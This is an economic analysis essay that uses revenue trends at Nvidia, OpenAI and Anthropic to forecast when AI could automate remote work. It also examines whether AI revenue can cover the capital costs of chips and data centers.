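In April 2025 Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, used revenue to estimate when AI would be able to do all remote work, meaning any job that a person can do from home. Labor receives about 60% of US output, and these jobs account for 46% of US wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives $30 trillion. Erdil reduced this to $20 trillion because other countries have fewer such jobs, and treated that as the annual revenue at which AI would have automated remote work.

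Erdil then projected when Nvidia's revenue would reach $20 trillion under three assumptions about growth. Nvidia publishes quarterly accounts, and its customers include cloud companies as well as AI developers, so its sales cover most of the industry. If revenue keeps growing at a constant percentage rate, it reaches $20 trillion in seven or eight years. If annualized revenue instead grows by about $20 billion each quarter, roughly as it had since early 2023, reaching $20 trillion takes centuries, which Erdil considered far too pessimistic. Erdil preferred an assumption between these two, in which the growth rate falls by about 30% each time revenue doubles.

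One formula covers all three. If the growth rate falls by a fraction f with each doubling, every doubling takes r = 1/(1 − f) times as long as the one before. When the first doubling takes a time T, n doublings take

T × (rⁿ − 1) ÷ (r − 1).

With f = 0.3, each doubling takes 1.43 times as long as the last. With f = 0.5, each takes twice as long, so growth is linear. With f = 0, the growth rate is constant, and n doublings take n × T in total.

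Nvidia's sales in the quarter before the forecast were $39.3 billion, or $157 billion a year. Reaching $20 trillion from there takes seven doublings, so at a constant growth rate over seven and a half years, sales would double about every 13 months. In Nvidia's latest quarter, which ended in October 2026, 21 months after the pre-forecast quarter, revenue was $115.8 billion, or $463 billion a year. That was 103% more than a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

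| Line | Predicted annualized revenue, October 2026 | Time from early 2025 to $20 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth | $490 billion | 7–8 years |
| Growth rate falls 30% per doubling | $440 billion | about 28 years |
| Linear growth | $300 billion | about 250 years |
| **Actual revenue** | **$463 billion** | – |

Nvidia's revenue has clearly grown faster than the linear projection, adding $44 billion of annualized revenue in an average quarter, more than twice what that projection assumes. The other two projections have barely diverged after less than two doublings, and the actual figure is halfway between them, so we can't yet tell from Nvidia's sales whether growth is slowing as Erdil expected.

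The next year should be more informative. Nvidia expects revenue to grow about 75% in its fiscal year 2028, which ends in January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). If growth fell from 103% to 75% over about one doubling of revenue, the growth rate would have dropped by about 27%, close to Erdil's 30%. But Nvidia has been raising its forecast, so growth may turn out higher.

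Nvidia's revenue is a poor test of whether AI can pay for its own growth, because its customers are the companies building data centers, and much of what they spend is investors' money. Nvidia's sales, at $463 billion a year, are more than twice the annual rate at which users were paying for generative AI in June. If investors overspend, Nvidia's revenue will stay on the constant-growth line until the crash.

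Erdil expected a slowdown mainly because of the history of the internet. The combined revenue of internet companies doubled about every year during the 1990s, from under $1 billion to $800 billion. After the dot-com boom ended, growth was about ten times slower. Erdil counted at most two doublings since 2000 after inflation, though revenue near Erdil's upper limit of $10 trillion would mean almost three.

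Rapid revenue growth can end suddenly, as it did for internet companies when they were earning about $1.5 trillion a year in today's money. Generative AI revenue would have to double about three more times from its June level to reach that, so by this comparison it still has considerable room to grow.

### The same method with AI developers' revenue

Erdil's lines can instead start from OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, which is closer to what users pay. Their combined run rate doubled in about four months to $105 billion in August 2026. Reaching $20 trillion would take another 7.6 doublings.

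| Starting point | First doubling | Constant growth | Rate falls 30% per doubling | Linear growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $105 billion, August 2026 | 4 months | 2.5 years | 11 years | 63 years |
| $105 billion, August 2026 | 6 months | 3.8 years | 16 years | 95 years |
| $105 billion, August 2026 | 12 months | 7.6 years | 32 years | 190 years |
| $131 billion, October 2026 | 9 months | 5.4 years | 22 years | 114 years |

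Every result is proportional to the first doubling time, so a few good or bad months change the forecast a lot. Revenue is already no longer doubling every four months. That pace would have brought the two companies to $160–180 billion by the end of October, but they reached about $131 billion. Their growth from August to October implies a doubling time of about nine months, which the last row uses. On Erdil's preferred line, revenue in that row reaches $20 trillion around 2048, close to Erdil's median date for the automation of remote work. Erdil also gave about a 30% chance that this automation would take only ten years.

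The assumed slowdown matters as much as the starting growth rate. In a discussion of Schubert's *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* (2026), Josh You of Epoch AI quoted an analysis by the investment firm ICONIQ, which found that once fast-growing software companies passed $50 million in revenue, their growth rates tended to fall by a third to a half each time revenue doubled. Erdil's assumed 30% drop per doubling is slightly more optimistic than that. If the growth rate fell by a third instead, the 22 years in the last row would become 27, and if it fell by half, they would become 114.

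Growth at OpenAI and Anthropic has not slowed the way it did at those companies. From the start of 2024 to August 2026, their combined revenue run rate doubled more than five times. If growth had slowed by a third with each doubling, the growth rate would have fallen by nine-tenths over that period. Instead, it more than doubled. One weak autumn is not enough to show that their growth now follows the usual pattern.

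The $20 trillion threshold is also uncertain, because it assumes that customers would pay AI companies as much as they now pay people. If AI did all remote work at a quarter of the wages, revenue would be $5 trillion, which Erdil's preferred line reaches in about ten years instead of 22. But revenue could exceed today's wages if cheaper work led customers to buy far more of it. Revenue is therefore a rough measure of how much work AI does, since the price of that work can change as much as the amount.

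### Whether anyone should extrapolate

The commentator Stefan Schubert argued in May 2026 that revenue growth had shifted the burden of proof to those who expect a dramatic slowdown. Schubert conceded that the trend might break, but if revenue keeps growing at anything like its recent rate, AI will become a large share of the economy within a decade. Earlier forecasts of human-level AI relied on contestable comparisons, for example between computers and brains. Forecasts based on revenue need much less theory, because revenue measures what people are willing to pay. Schubert also rejected the idea that the revenue was merely hype, because it is less plausible that people are wrong about the value of a product they use every day than that investors are wrong about a company's future.

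Yarrow Bouchard replied that a trend predicts nothing unless its cause is known, and called extrapolating without one "mysticism". Bouchard argued that an accelerating car will not eventually exceed the speed of light, and that fast-growing companies such as Tesla would have taken over the world economy if a few good years were a reliable guide. No investor, in Bouchard's view, buys a stock just because its price has been rising. The revenue so far would also be expected if AI had useful but narrow applications, or if there were an investment bubble, and Bouchard thought most professional investors believed one or the other.

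Bouchard is right to ask what causes the growth, and there are known causes. In You and Bye's analysis, they are *progress*, in which better models can do more, and *diffusion*, in which more people use what models can already do. Diffusion slows within a few years as a product reaches most of its possible customers. Progress can start a new wave of diffusion each time models learn to do another kind of work, as chatbots did in 2023 and coding agents did in 2026. On this account, revenue will keep growing quickly if AI can take on further large kinds of work, such as long projects or office work outside programming. That depends on the technology and, as Bouchard says, can't be determined from a revenue chart.

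Schubert's point about users is right for people who pay for their own subscriptions. It is harder to apply to employers, who pay for tools their programmers enjoy but may struggle, as Uber did, to measure what the company gets in return.

Josh You went further than Schubert in the same discussion, arguing that Anthropic's growth had ruled out language models being just another advance like the internet or the smartphone, which brought their leading companies about $1 trillion a year. That claim seems too strong, because the whole AI industry earned less than a fifth of that amount at the time, and its revenue could still follow an ordinary S-shaped curve and level off at $1 trillion.

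Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, used revenue to estimate when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Larsen defined AGI as roughly the point at which losing its AI systems would slow AI research more than losing its people. Larsen guessed, fairly confidently, that the leading company's annual revenue would then be between $100 billion and $10 trillion. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for three years, to about $10 billion at the end of 2025. If tenfold growth continued, Anthropic would pass through that range between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, but Larsen expected growth to slow.

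Anthropic is close to the schedule so far, with $81 billion in October. The forecast looks precise only because revenue growing tenfold a year would cross its hundredfold range, or 6.6 doublings, in two years. Crossing it would take Anthropic five years if revenue doubled every nine months, and about 17 if the growth rate also fell 30% per doubling. The top of the range is also somewhat circular, because no company can earn $10 trillion a year from AI unless its systems do a large part of the world's work. Anyone who predicts that revenue has already assumed such systems, so a person who thinks AGI is decades away will reject the forecast.

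You and Bye report that the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, has proposed a model that relates AI revenue to the automation of coding and AI research. If that relationship is stable, revenue can serve as a public measure of AI capability. Falling prices would change the relationship, because the same amount of automated work would bring in less money.

Past forecasts of AI revenue have mostly been too low. In October 2026, Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion of annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Across all the forecasts he scored, AI experts did better than superforecasters but were still too cautious, and company leaders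 were slightly too optimistic.

These results favor Schubert's side only mildly, because anyone who habitually guesses high will score well in a boom. The superforecasters' error was also smaller than it sounds. They were about six months off, since the companies reached the level forecast for the end of the year around the middle of it.

### How much partial automation would bring in

AI companies can earn a great deal without automating all remote work. Suppose AI did a fifth of it and sellers charged a quarter of the wages they replaced:

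$20 trillion × 1/5 × 1/4 = $1 trillion a year.

Customers would keep the other $3 trillion as savings. If revenue starts at $131 billion and first doubles in nine months, it reaches $1 trillion in early 2029 at a constant growth rate, in early 2030 on Erdil's preferred projection, and in late 2031 with linear growth. These dates are less than three years apart, whereas the projected dates for reaching $20 trillion span more than a century. Reaching $1 trillion would require only a moderate extension of the growth so far.

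Automating a fifth of remote work could support roughly today's level of AI investment, but it couldn't pay for several more years of rapid growth. The $1 trillion it would bring in would about match spending on AI chips and data centers in 2026, if sellers spent every dollar on compute and nothing on staff, running costs or returns to investors. If spending kept growing 70% a year, it would reach almost $5 trillion in 2029. To earn that much, AI would have to do half of all remote work at half the wage cost.

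This estimate may be too low, because cheaper work attracts new buyers. A small company that could never afford a team of analysts might pay for AI to do the same job. If customers bought three times as much of this work, revenue would be $3 trillion at the same price. The estimate may also be too high, because most jobs mix tasks that AI can do with others that it can't. An employer whose staff save a fifth of their time doesn't save a fifth of their wages unless it cuts jobs or sells more. Otherwise AI only adds to its costs, so it will not pay much for it.

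Competition also limits the price. *Open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, are often much cheaper than the leading models. Suppose a task takes $40 of an employee's time. An open-weight model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 75% of the time, and the employee redoes the failures, so the average cost is $2 + $10 = $12. A leading model succeeds 95% of the time, so redoing its failures costs an average of $2 per task. Its seller can therefore charge up to $10, a quarter of the wage cost. If the open-weight model improves to a 90% success rate and the leading model stays the same, the average cost of using the open-weight model falls to $6, and the leading model's seller can charge only $4. The same fifth of remote work would then bring in $400 billion a year instead of $1 trillion.

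Sellers therefore depend on staying ahead, which the leaders have managed so far. Chinese developers, several of which release open-weight models, were each earning under $1 billion a year when You and Bye checked. But a company that gives its model away can force down other companies' prices without earning much itself, so its effect would appear in the leaders' accounts. Anthropic's $600 million of price cuts and discounts may be an early sign of this, though they amounted to only about 3% of its third-quarter revenue.

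Evans compares AI developers with mobile phone operators. Mobile data traffic grew more than 1,500-fold over 15 years. The operators earn about $1 trillion a year from their networks and spend about $200 billion a year on them, yet their share prices have been flat for decades because other companies built the valuable services that use the data. Evans also cites TSMC, which has almost no competition in the most advanced chips because few companies can afford the rising cost of factories. Rising costs could similarly leave only a few AI developers, with the power to set prices. But TSMC's profit last year was $56 billion, less than half that of Apple, which uses TSMC's chips in all its products.

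Evans does not claim that any of these cases predicts AI's future, but the mobile example shows that capacity can grow without good returns for investors. Traffic grew about 1.6-fold a year for 15 years while mobile operators' share prices stayed roughly flat. Operators could keep investing because they limited their spending to what customers' steady bills could cover. AI developers are trying to multiply their spending, so they need new investors who expect better returns than phone company shareholders have had.

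According to PitchBook (2026), Anthropic's $965 billion valuation requires revenue of $345–450 billion in 2030 and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers) of 40–50%. Revenue would have to grow 50–60% a year from its October level, which is much slower than Anthropic has ever grown, so the valuation already allows for a considerable slowdown. If the gross margin fell below 35%, PitchBook estimates that the company would be worth 70–81% less. Price competition is therefore a greater danger to Anthropic's investors than a moderate slowdown in demand.

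Developers might also decide not to sell their strongest models, because they consider them unsafe or want to use them for their own research. To customers, progress would seem to have stopped. You and Bye expect that revenue would keep growing for a while even then, as more people adopted existing models. They argue that if OpenAI and Anthropic together pass $300 billion a year by August 2027, AI will eventually become a trillion-dollar industry even if models never improve again.

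That estimate assumes that every developer halts. If only one developer withheld models, its rivals would take its customers. If all the leading developers withheld models while open-weight models kept improving, the gap between leading and open-weight models would narrow, and the price in the example above would fall from $10 towards $4. The withheld models would also occupy chips that could otherwise serve customers.

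A developer could recover some of this income indirectly. It might use a withheld model to design cheaper models that it can sell, or to make finished products, such as software or drug designs, that it can sell without giving anyone access to the model. Such products would take time to develop, and until they sold, investors or revenue from older models would have to pay for the compute.

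## How much compute a dollar of revenue can pay for

A company that buys AI chips pays for them at once and earns the money back over several years, so a year's revenue need not match a year's capex. It does have to cover the capital charge, the yearly payment that returns the investment with interest. For each dollar invested,

capital charge = r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

where r is the yearly return that investors require and n is the asset's life in years. The formula sets the payment so that all n of them, discounted at the rate r, add up to the dollar invested.

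Investors who want a 10% annual return on $1 trillion of equipment that lasts five years need to receive about $264 billion a year. In the first year, $100 billion of this is their return and $164 billion repays part of the original investment. In the second year, they are owed a return on only the remaining $836 billion, so more of the payment goes to repayment, and the fifth payment clears the balance.

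| Yearly charge on $1 trillion of equipment | 5.75% return | 10% return | 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-year life | $372 billion | $402 billion | $438 billion |
| Five-year life | $236 billion | $264 billion | $298 billion |
| Six-year life | $202 billion | $230 billion | $264 billion |
| Eight-year life | $159 billion | $187 billion | $223 billion |

At a 10% return, shortening the chips' life from five years to three raises the annual charge by 52%. With a five-year life, cutting the return from 10% to 5.75% lowers the charge by only 11%. The chips' life matters more than the return because most of the charge on a short-lived asset repays the purchase price.

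Buildings and power connections outlast the chips. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) attributes around 80% of a data center's cost to chips and other gear. If the other 20% lasted 20 years, the annual charge on $1 trillion would fall from $264 billion to about $235 billion. The examples below nevertheless assume that everything lasts five years.

### How long AI chips stay useful

The large cloud companies spread the cost of their chips over about six years in their accounts, and critics think three would be more honest. The investor Michael Burry estimates that the largest technology companies will understate their depreciation, the yearly expense they book for aging equipment, by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Cooper (2026) examined the companies' estimates in *Hyperscaler depreciation* and was not convinced they were unreasonable. Cooper worries more that US accounting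 rules don't require companies to split an asset into parts with different lives, which makes depreciation a poor guide to future spending.

The chips themselves rarely wear out in that time. Zeoli (2026), in *How Long Does a GPU Last?*, found that cloud companies kept three older Nvidia models, the K80, V100 and P100, in service for seven to nine years after launch, and never retired a model because its chips had stopped working. A research cluster with 448 A100s and 608 H100s needed six replacement cards, an annual rate of 0.36% for the A100s and 0.82% for the H100s. The H100 figure is very rough because it rests on two cards in five months. Zeoli points out that the often-quoted 9% yearly failure rate from Meta's training of Llama 3 counts interrupted jobs, most of which needed only a restart.

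A chip that still works can be a bad investment, because each new generation does more work per dollar and customers will pay for an old chip only what the same work would cost on a new one. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) treats as separate questions whether a company spreads the cost of its chips over too many years and whether the chips earn more than they cost to fund. That old chips still run does not answer either question.

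This makes a chip's income fall over time, whereas the formula above assumes level payments. Suppose rents fall by a factor of 1.4 each year, in line with price-performance. To return 10% a year over five years, $1 trillion of equipment has to bring in $436 billion in its first year and only $114 billion in its fifth. Keeping the chips for nine years would lower the first-year figure only to $394 billion, because the extra four years bring in so little.

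It would still make sense to run the chips for that long. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of capacity for 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power costs about $800 a year per H100-equivalent. In the falling-rent example, a chip whose system cost $50,000 would rent for about $21,800 a year at first, and its rent would take about ten years to fall to the cost of its power. Two-thirds of its income over those ten years would come in the first three. So a chip can run for nine years, according to the cloud companies' records, and still need to earn back most of its cost in about three, which is roughly the period the critics have in mind.

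Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen about 30% that year. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also argues that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. For now, owners of older chips are doing better than the example assumes. But the rise in rents came from a shortage, and if the supply of chips caught up with demand, rents could fall by more than a factor of 1.4 a year for a while. A five-year life with level income is a reasonable middle assumption, though it overstates the returns on investments made just before a glut.

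### What growth hides

When capex grows quickly, most of the spending is recent, and the payments due on earlier spending look small beside it. If capex doubles every year, the previous five years' spending adds up to

1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 + 1/32 = 0.97

times this year's capex. Multiplying by 0.264 gives a charge of 26% of current capex. Slower growth raises that share quickly. The table again assumes five-year assets, a 10% return and payments that start the year after purchase.

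| Yearly growth in capex | Previous five years' capex, relative to this year's | Charge on it, relative to this year's capex |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 0.97 | 26% |
| 1.7× | 1.33 | 35% |
| 1.5× | 1.74 | 46% |
| 1.2× | 2.99 | 79% |
| 1.1× | 3.79 | 100% |
| None | 5.00 | 132% |

The charge equals current capex exactly when spending grows at the required rate of return, here 10% a year. If spending grows more slowly, the industry has to pay its investors more each year than it spends on new equipment.

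The annual charge keeps rising after spending stops growing. Suppose capex doubles each year until it reaches $1 trillion, then stays there. The charge is $256 billion in the year capex reaches $1 trillion, $511 billion a year later, $989 billion after three years and $1.32 trillion after five. Revenue therefore has to grow about fivefold after capex levels off, just to pay for chips the companies were already buying or had planned to replace. Revenue that covers the charge throughout a boom can still be far too low to sustain the industry at a constant size.

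### Power, staff and research

Power adds only $800 a year per H100-equivalent, about 6% of the capital charge on a $50,000 system. That figure is based on the capacity of whole data centers, so it includes most of the cooling, but it excludes repairs and network connections.

Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or 58% of its revenue, according to *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026). Its employee donation program took another 12%, and everything else, including staff and the cloud companies' sales commissions, took about 33%. If we leave out the donations as unusual, an AI developer with the same other costs could spend at most 67 cents of each revenue dollar on compute without making a loss.

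Those 67 cents can support about $2.40 of equipment, since each dollar of equipment costs about 26 cents a year in capital charges and 2 cents in power. If chips last only three years, the figure falls to $1.60. Each dollar of *new* capex requires about 40 cents of revenue if capex doubles each year, 55 cents if it grows 70%, $1.25 if it grows 20% and $2.10 if it doesn't grow at all.

By this measure, the industry is not yet covering its costs. Spending on AI chips and data centers is almost $1 trillion a year and has grown roughly 1.7-fold a year, so covering it requires about $550 billion of revenue, about three times what customers were paying for generative AI in June 2026. The true gap is smaller, because companies such as Meta use some of the chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos, and the June figure excludes their income from that work. The gap is also narrowing for now,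 since AI revenue has been growing faster than capital spending.

Much of the compute that revenue pays for goes to training models and running experiments, which earn nothing until a better model goes on sale. Anthropic has reported a margin of 80%, but Dina (2026) points out in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears* that this excludes the cost of training its models. If the same margin held in the third quarter, serving customers cost at most 20% of revenue while all compute cost 58%, so at most about a third of Anthropic's compute spending went directly to serving paying customers.

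Revenue from the chips that serve customers has to cover the cost of the rest. An H100-equivalent bought at $50,000 costs about $14,000 a year, including power. If one chip in three serves customers, each serving chip has to bring in about $42,000 a year to cover all three, before Anthropic pays any staff. A developer could raise its profits immediately by training less, but it would soon be selling an outdated model, so training is better understood as a recurring cost of staying in the business than as an optional investment.

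### Revenue per chip

In April 2025 Erdil estimated that the AI industry earned about $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, close to the world's economic output per person. The estimate divided annual revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars by a world stock in the low millions of H100-equivalents. The figure had not grown since ChatGPT's release, although models had become far more capable, so all the growth in total revenue had come from running more chips. Erdil saw no reason for revenue per H100-equivalent to rise dramatically before AI automates much of the economy, and would not have been surprised if it fell before 2030.

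Annual revenue per H100-equivalent seems to have fallen for the industry as a whole. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025. If that stock kept growing by a factor of 2.6 to 3 a year, it reached about 27 million by June 2026, when customers were paying about $175 billion a year, or $6,500 per H100-equivalent. Both this figure and Erdil's could easily be off by half, so the direction of change is uncertain.

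OpenAI's annualized revenue per H100-equivalent was about $20,000 at the end of 2023, $14,000 at the end of 2024 and $12,000 at the end of 2025. If its compute grows fourfold in 2026, as Epoch AI thought likely, its current run rate of $50 billion would amount to a little over $7,000 per H100-equivalent. Including that projection, the figure falls by a factor of about 1.4 a year on average. The cost of computing power has been falling about as fast, so OpenAI's revenue per dollar spent on compute stays about the same.

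Newer chips need less revenue per H100-equivalent to pay for themselves. Nesov's figures imply a price of $22,000 per H100-equivalent in 2026, which gives a capital charge of $5,800 a year. Amazon's New Carlisle site cost $50,000 per H100-equivalent, which gives a charge of $13,200. Annual revenue of $7,000 per H100-equivalent would cover the lower charge but only about half of the higher one, before any staff costs. Whether revenue covers the capital charge therefore depends as much on the price developers pay for capacity as on how much they earn.

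Thomas Larsen's forecast started from tenfold yearly revenue growth at Anthropic, but one respondent pointed out that this growth came partly from moving compute from research to customers, which Anthropic can't keep doing. Its compute would only about triple in 2027, so another tenfold rise in revenue would require each unit of compute to bring in more than three times as much. Growing tenfold again in 2028 would require another increase of that size.

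Anthropic has raised its revenue per unit of compute. At the end of 2025 it was earning at most $9,000 a year per H100-equivalent. By October 2026 the figure was perhaps $16,000, if the company is on course for the 5–6 gigawatts of compute that outside forecasters expected by the end of the year. If revenue grew tenfold a year and compute threefold a year for two more years, the figure would reach about $180,000, more than most professionals earn. That could happen only if each H100-equivalent did work worth a professional's salary and Anthropic kept most of the value.

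The accounts show the same rise in dollar terms. Tully reports the company's own measure of "compute efficiency", which is revenue divided by spending on compute and infrastructure. The other figures in the table are calculated from quarterly and nine-month totals reported by 吕 and by Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies.

| Anthropic | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute | Operating result |
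|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $2.0 billion | $3.0 billion | $0.69 | – |
| Q1 2026 | $4.7 billion | $3.3 billion | $1.41 | −$1.7 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 | +$1.0 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 | −$0.6 billion |

Over these three quarters, revenue grew 8.3-fold, as compute spending rose 3.3-fold and revenue per dollar of compute rose 2.5-fold. The rise in revenue per dollar contributed almost as much to growth as the rise in spending, whereas Erdil expected revenue to track the supply of chips. Coding agents gave customers a reason to pay more for each hour of chip time.

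Then the ratio fell by 17% in a single quarter, mainly because of the price of compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5 billion in the third quarter on its expensive short-term contracts, which was half its compute bill. Assuming the same capacity would have cost a third less under long-term contracts, Anthropic would have saved about $1.7 billion and made an operating profit of $1.1 billion. Even a much smaller discount would have been enough to avoid the loss.

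### Falling prices

A developer's annual revenue per chip is the price of each task multiplied by the number of tasks a chip can do in a year. Both are changing fast. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) measures the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. Since 2023, that cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, at a cost of about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

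Chip performance per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year, so most of the fall in the price per task must come from smaller models, better software or lower profit margins. If software improvements let each chip do nine times as many tasks while the price per task fell 13-fold, a fully used chip would bring in 1.4 times less revenue each year. This matches the decline at OpenAI, but the estimates are so rough that the close agreement is partly luck.

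Cheaper tasks need not reduce a developer's income if customers buy many more of them. But thirteen times as many would be a large increase for any market, and a law firm only needs to check so many contracts. Developers have kept revenue growing mostly by selling new kinds of work, which customers will pay a high price for while few models can do it.

That period seems to be short. *AI智力进入大降价时代* (2026), an account of the same research on the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, reports that the cost of a capability falls fastest just after a model first achieves it, by 66% a quarter, and that the decline slows only after about two years. If prices fell as quickly as costs, a model that sold for $100 per job at launch would have to compete with $34 alternatives after three months and $12 ones after six. Its developer would then have to recover its training costs within a few months or have a successor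 ready by then.

In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues that free models threaten the leading AI companies less than it appears, because those companies' own models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. This should help them keep customers, but it does less for their profits, since they have to pass on most of the savings if a rival can match them.

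Roodman's figures also overstate how fast most customers' bills are falling. TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026) notes that the study does not measure average prices. Few customers switch to the cheapest adequate model every quarter, developers may train models specifically for benchmarks, and many buyers want the best model available. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts totaled $600 million, far less than a 47% fall in prices would have cost the company.

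OpenAI's price cuts have coincided with faster growth. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that attributes OpenAI's third-quarter recovery to new models, aggressive price cuts and a bigger push into agents. OpenAI's business with companies doubled that quarter and now provides more than half its revenue, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (金融界, 2026). Customers respond to lower prices, but it is impossible to tell from revenue alone whether the extra sales were profitable.

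### Profits and losses at OpenAI and Anthropic

| | Revenue | Operating result | Result per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $0.39 billion | −$3.0 billion | −$7.72 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.6 billion | −$8.1 billion | −$1.76 |
| Anthropic, first nine months of 2026 | $33.2 billion | −$1.3 billion | −$0.04 |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | −$20.9 billion | −$1.60 |
| OpenAI, Q2 2026 | $6.7 billion | −$10.1 billion (adjusted) | −$1.50 |
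| OpenAI, Q3 2026 | $10.0 billion | −$10.9 billion (adjusted) | −$1.09 |

The Anthropic figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Almazora, and OpenAI's for 2025 come from leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Anthropic went from losing almost eight dollars for every dollar it earned to nearly covering its full operating costs, including research and training new models, within two years. This is the best evidence so far that revenue can pay for a leading developer's compute while that compute grows severalfold each year.

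Anthropic had net losses of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026 and $23.3 billion in the third quarter, mostly because notes that investors can convert into its shares rose in value, which cost the company no cash. Its operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of the year, according to Sacra. Anthropic also reports an adjusted operating margin of 15% for the third quarter, down from 19%, but this overstates its profitability because it leaves out stock-based pay, a real cost to shareholders.

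OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. Its adjusted loss also excludes stock-based pay, which 金融界 puts at $2.6 billion in the third quarter. With that pay included, OpenAI lost about $1.35 for each dollar of revenue. Between the second and third quarters, its revenue rose by $3.3 billion and its adjusted costs by $4.1 billion, so its adjusted loss grew even though its margin improved. Even if costs had stopped rising in September, revenue would have had to double for OpenAI to break even on the adjusted measure.

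OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI. Its revenue for the year will be about $35 billion if the fourth quarter matches September's pace. That is about 70 cents of revenue per dollar of compute, the same ratio Anthropic had at the end of 2025. OpenAI's ratio may rise as Anthropic's did, since more of its revenue now comes from companies. But OpenAI also runs a very popular free service that uses compute and brings in little revenue, and it books less revenue than Anthropic would on some sales through cloud partners.

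Anthropic has mostly rented its compute, so the capital charge hardly appears in its accounts as an investment. Its capex in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million. The companies that own the chips pay for them upfront and recover the cost, with a return, through Anthropic's bills. Tully reports that Anthropic is starting to buy chips for some dedicated data centers. That should lower its cost per chip, but Anthropic will lose the money if the chips sit idle.

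Anthropic has already taken on much of the risk through its contracts. Tully counted $630 billion in infrastructure agreements, and Anthropic cannot cancel about 70% of them by value. It must pay for that capacity whether or not it uses it. According to 吕, about $69.8 billion of Anthropic's total commitments falls due in the year to September 2027. If 67 cents of each revenue dollar is available for compute, Anthropic needs about $104 billion of revenue that year to cover that amount, about 30% more than its October run rate. If revenue keeps doubling every nine months, the run rate will reach $104 billion by about February.

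Anthropic's commitments will be harder to cover in later years. Those due by the end of 2030 average $105 billion a year, which requires about $157 billion of annual revenue, and Anthropic will sign more contracts if it keeps growing. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) concludes that revenue must reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year to recoup the spending. Williams thinks Anthropic could easily manage this if its revenue kept growing exponentially, but could struggle if demand for its coding products is close to saturation.

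### Bain's $2 trillion and Cahn's $600 billion

The consulting firm Bain (2025) projected that the world's computing needs could reach 200 gigawatts by 2030 and that building the data centers would take about $500 billion of capex a year. It concluded that the industry would need $2 trillion in annual revenue to support that spending, based on the ratio of capex to revenue that cloud companies can sustain. It estimated that revenue would still fall $800 billion short even if companies moved all their own computing budgets to the cloud and reinvested the savings that AI was expected to bring in sales, marketing, customer support and research.

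Bain's ratio of four dollars of revenue for each dollar of capex is high because it describes established cloud companies, which have many other costs and earn large profits. With the cost assumptions used here, the $500 billion a year of capex that Bain projected would need about $1 trillion of annual revenue, less than the $1.2 trillion that Bain thought companies could find. But AI capex in 2026 reached almost twice Bain's projection. Sustaining $1 trillion a year would need about $2.1 trillion of annual revenue, or $4 trillion by Bain's ratio.

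David Cahn, a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, asked in 2024 where the AI industry would get $600 billion a year in revenue. He started with Nvidia's expected data center sales of about $150 billion a year and doubled them, because chips were about half the cost of a data center. He doubled the result again so that the companies using the chips would earn a 50% gross margin. The same method gives about $1.85 trillion when applied to Nvidia's latest annualized revenue of $463 billion.

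Cahn's rule requires two dollars of revenue for each dollar of capex. It compares one year's revenue with one year's purchases, although the chips last for several years, so it overstates the revenue a fast-growing industry needs. The rule is about right for an industry that has stopped growing, for which the calculation above gives $2.10. Revenue has not yet reached Cahn's original $600 billion. If it doubles every nine months from its June level, it will get there around October 2027, when the chips Cahn was writing about will be about three years old.

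In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), Cahn concluded that only artificial general intelligence could justify the investments then under discussion, which included data centers needing 100 or even 250 gigawatts. Cahn thought progress in models had tapered off. At the time, ChatGPT's annual revenue was a little over $12 billion and Anthropic's was just over $5 billion. Models have since improved a great deal, and the two companies' combined revenue has grown more than sevenfold.

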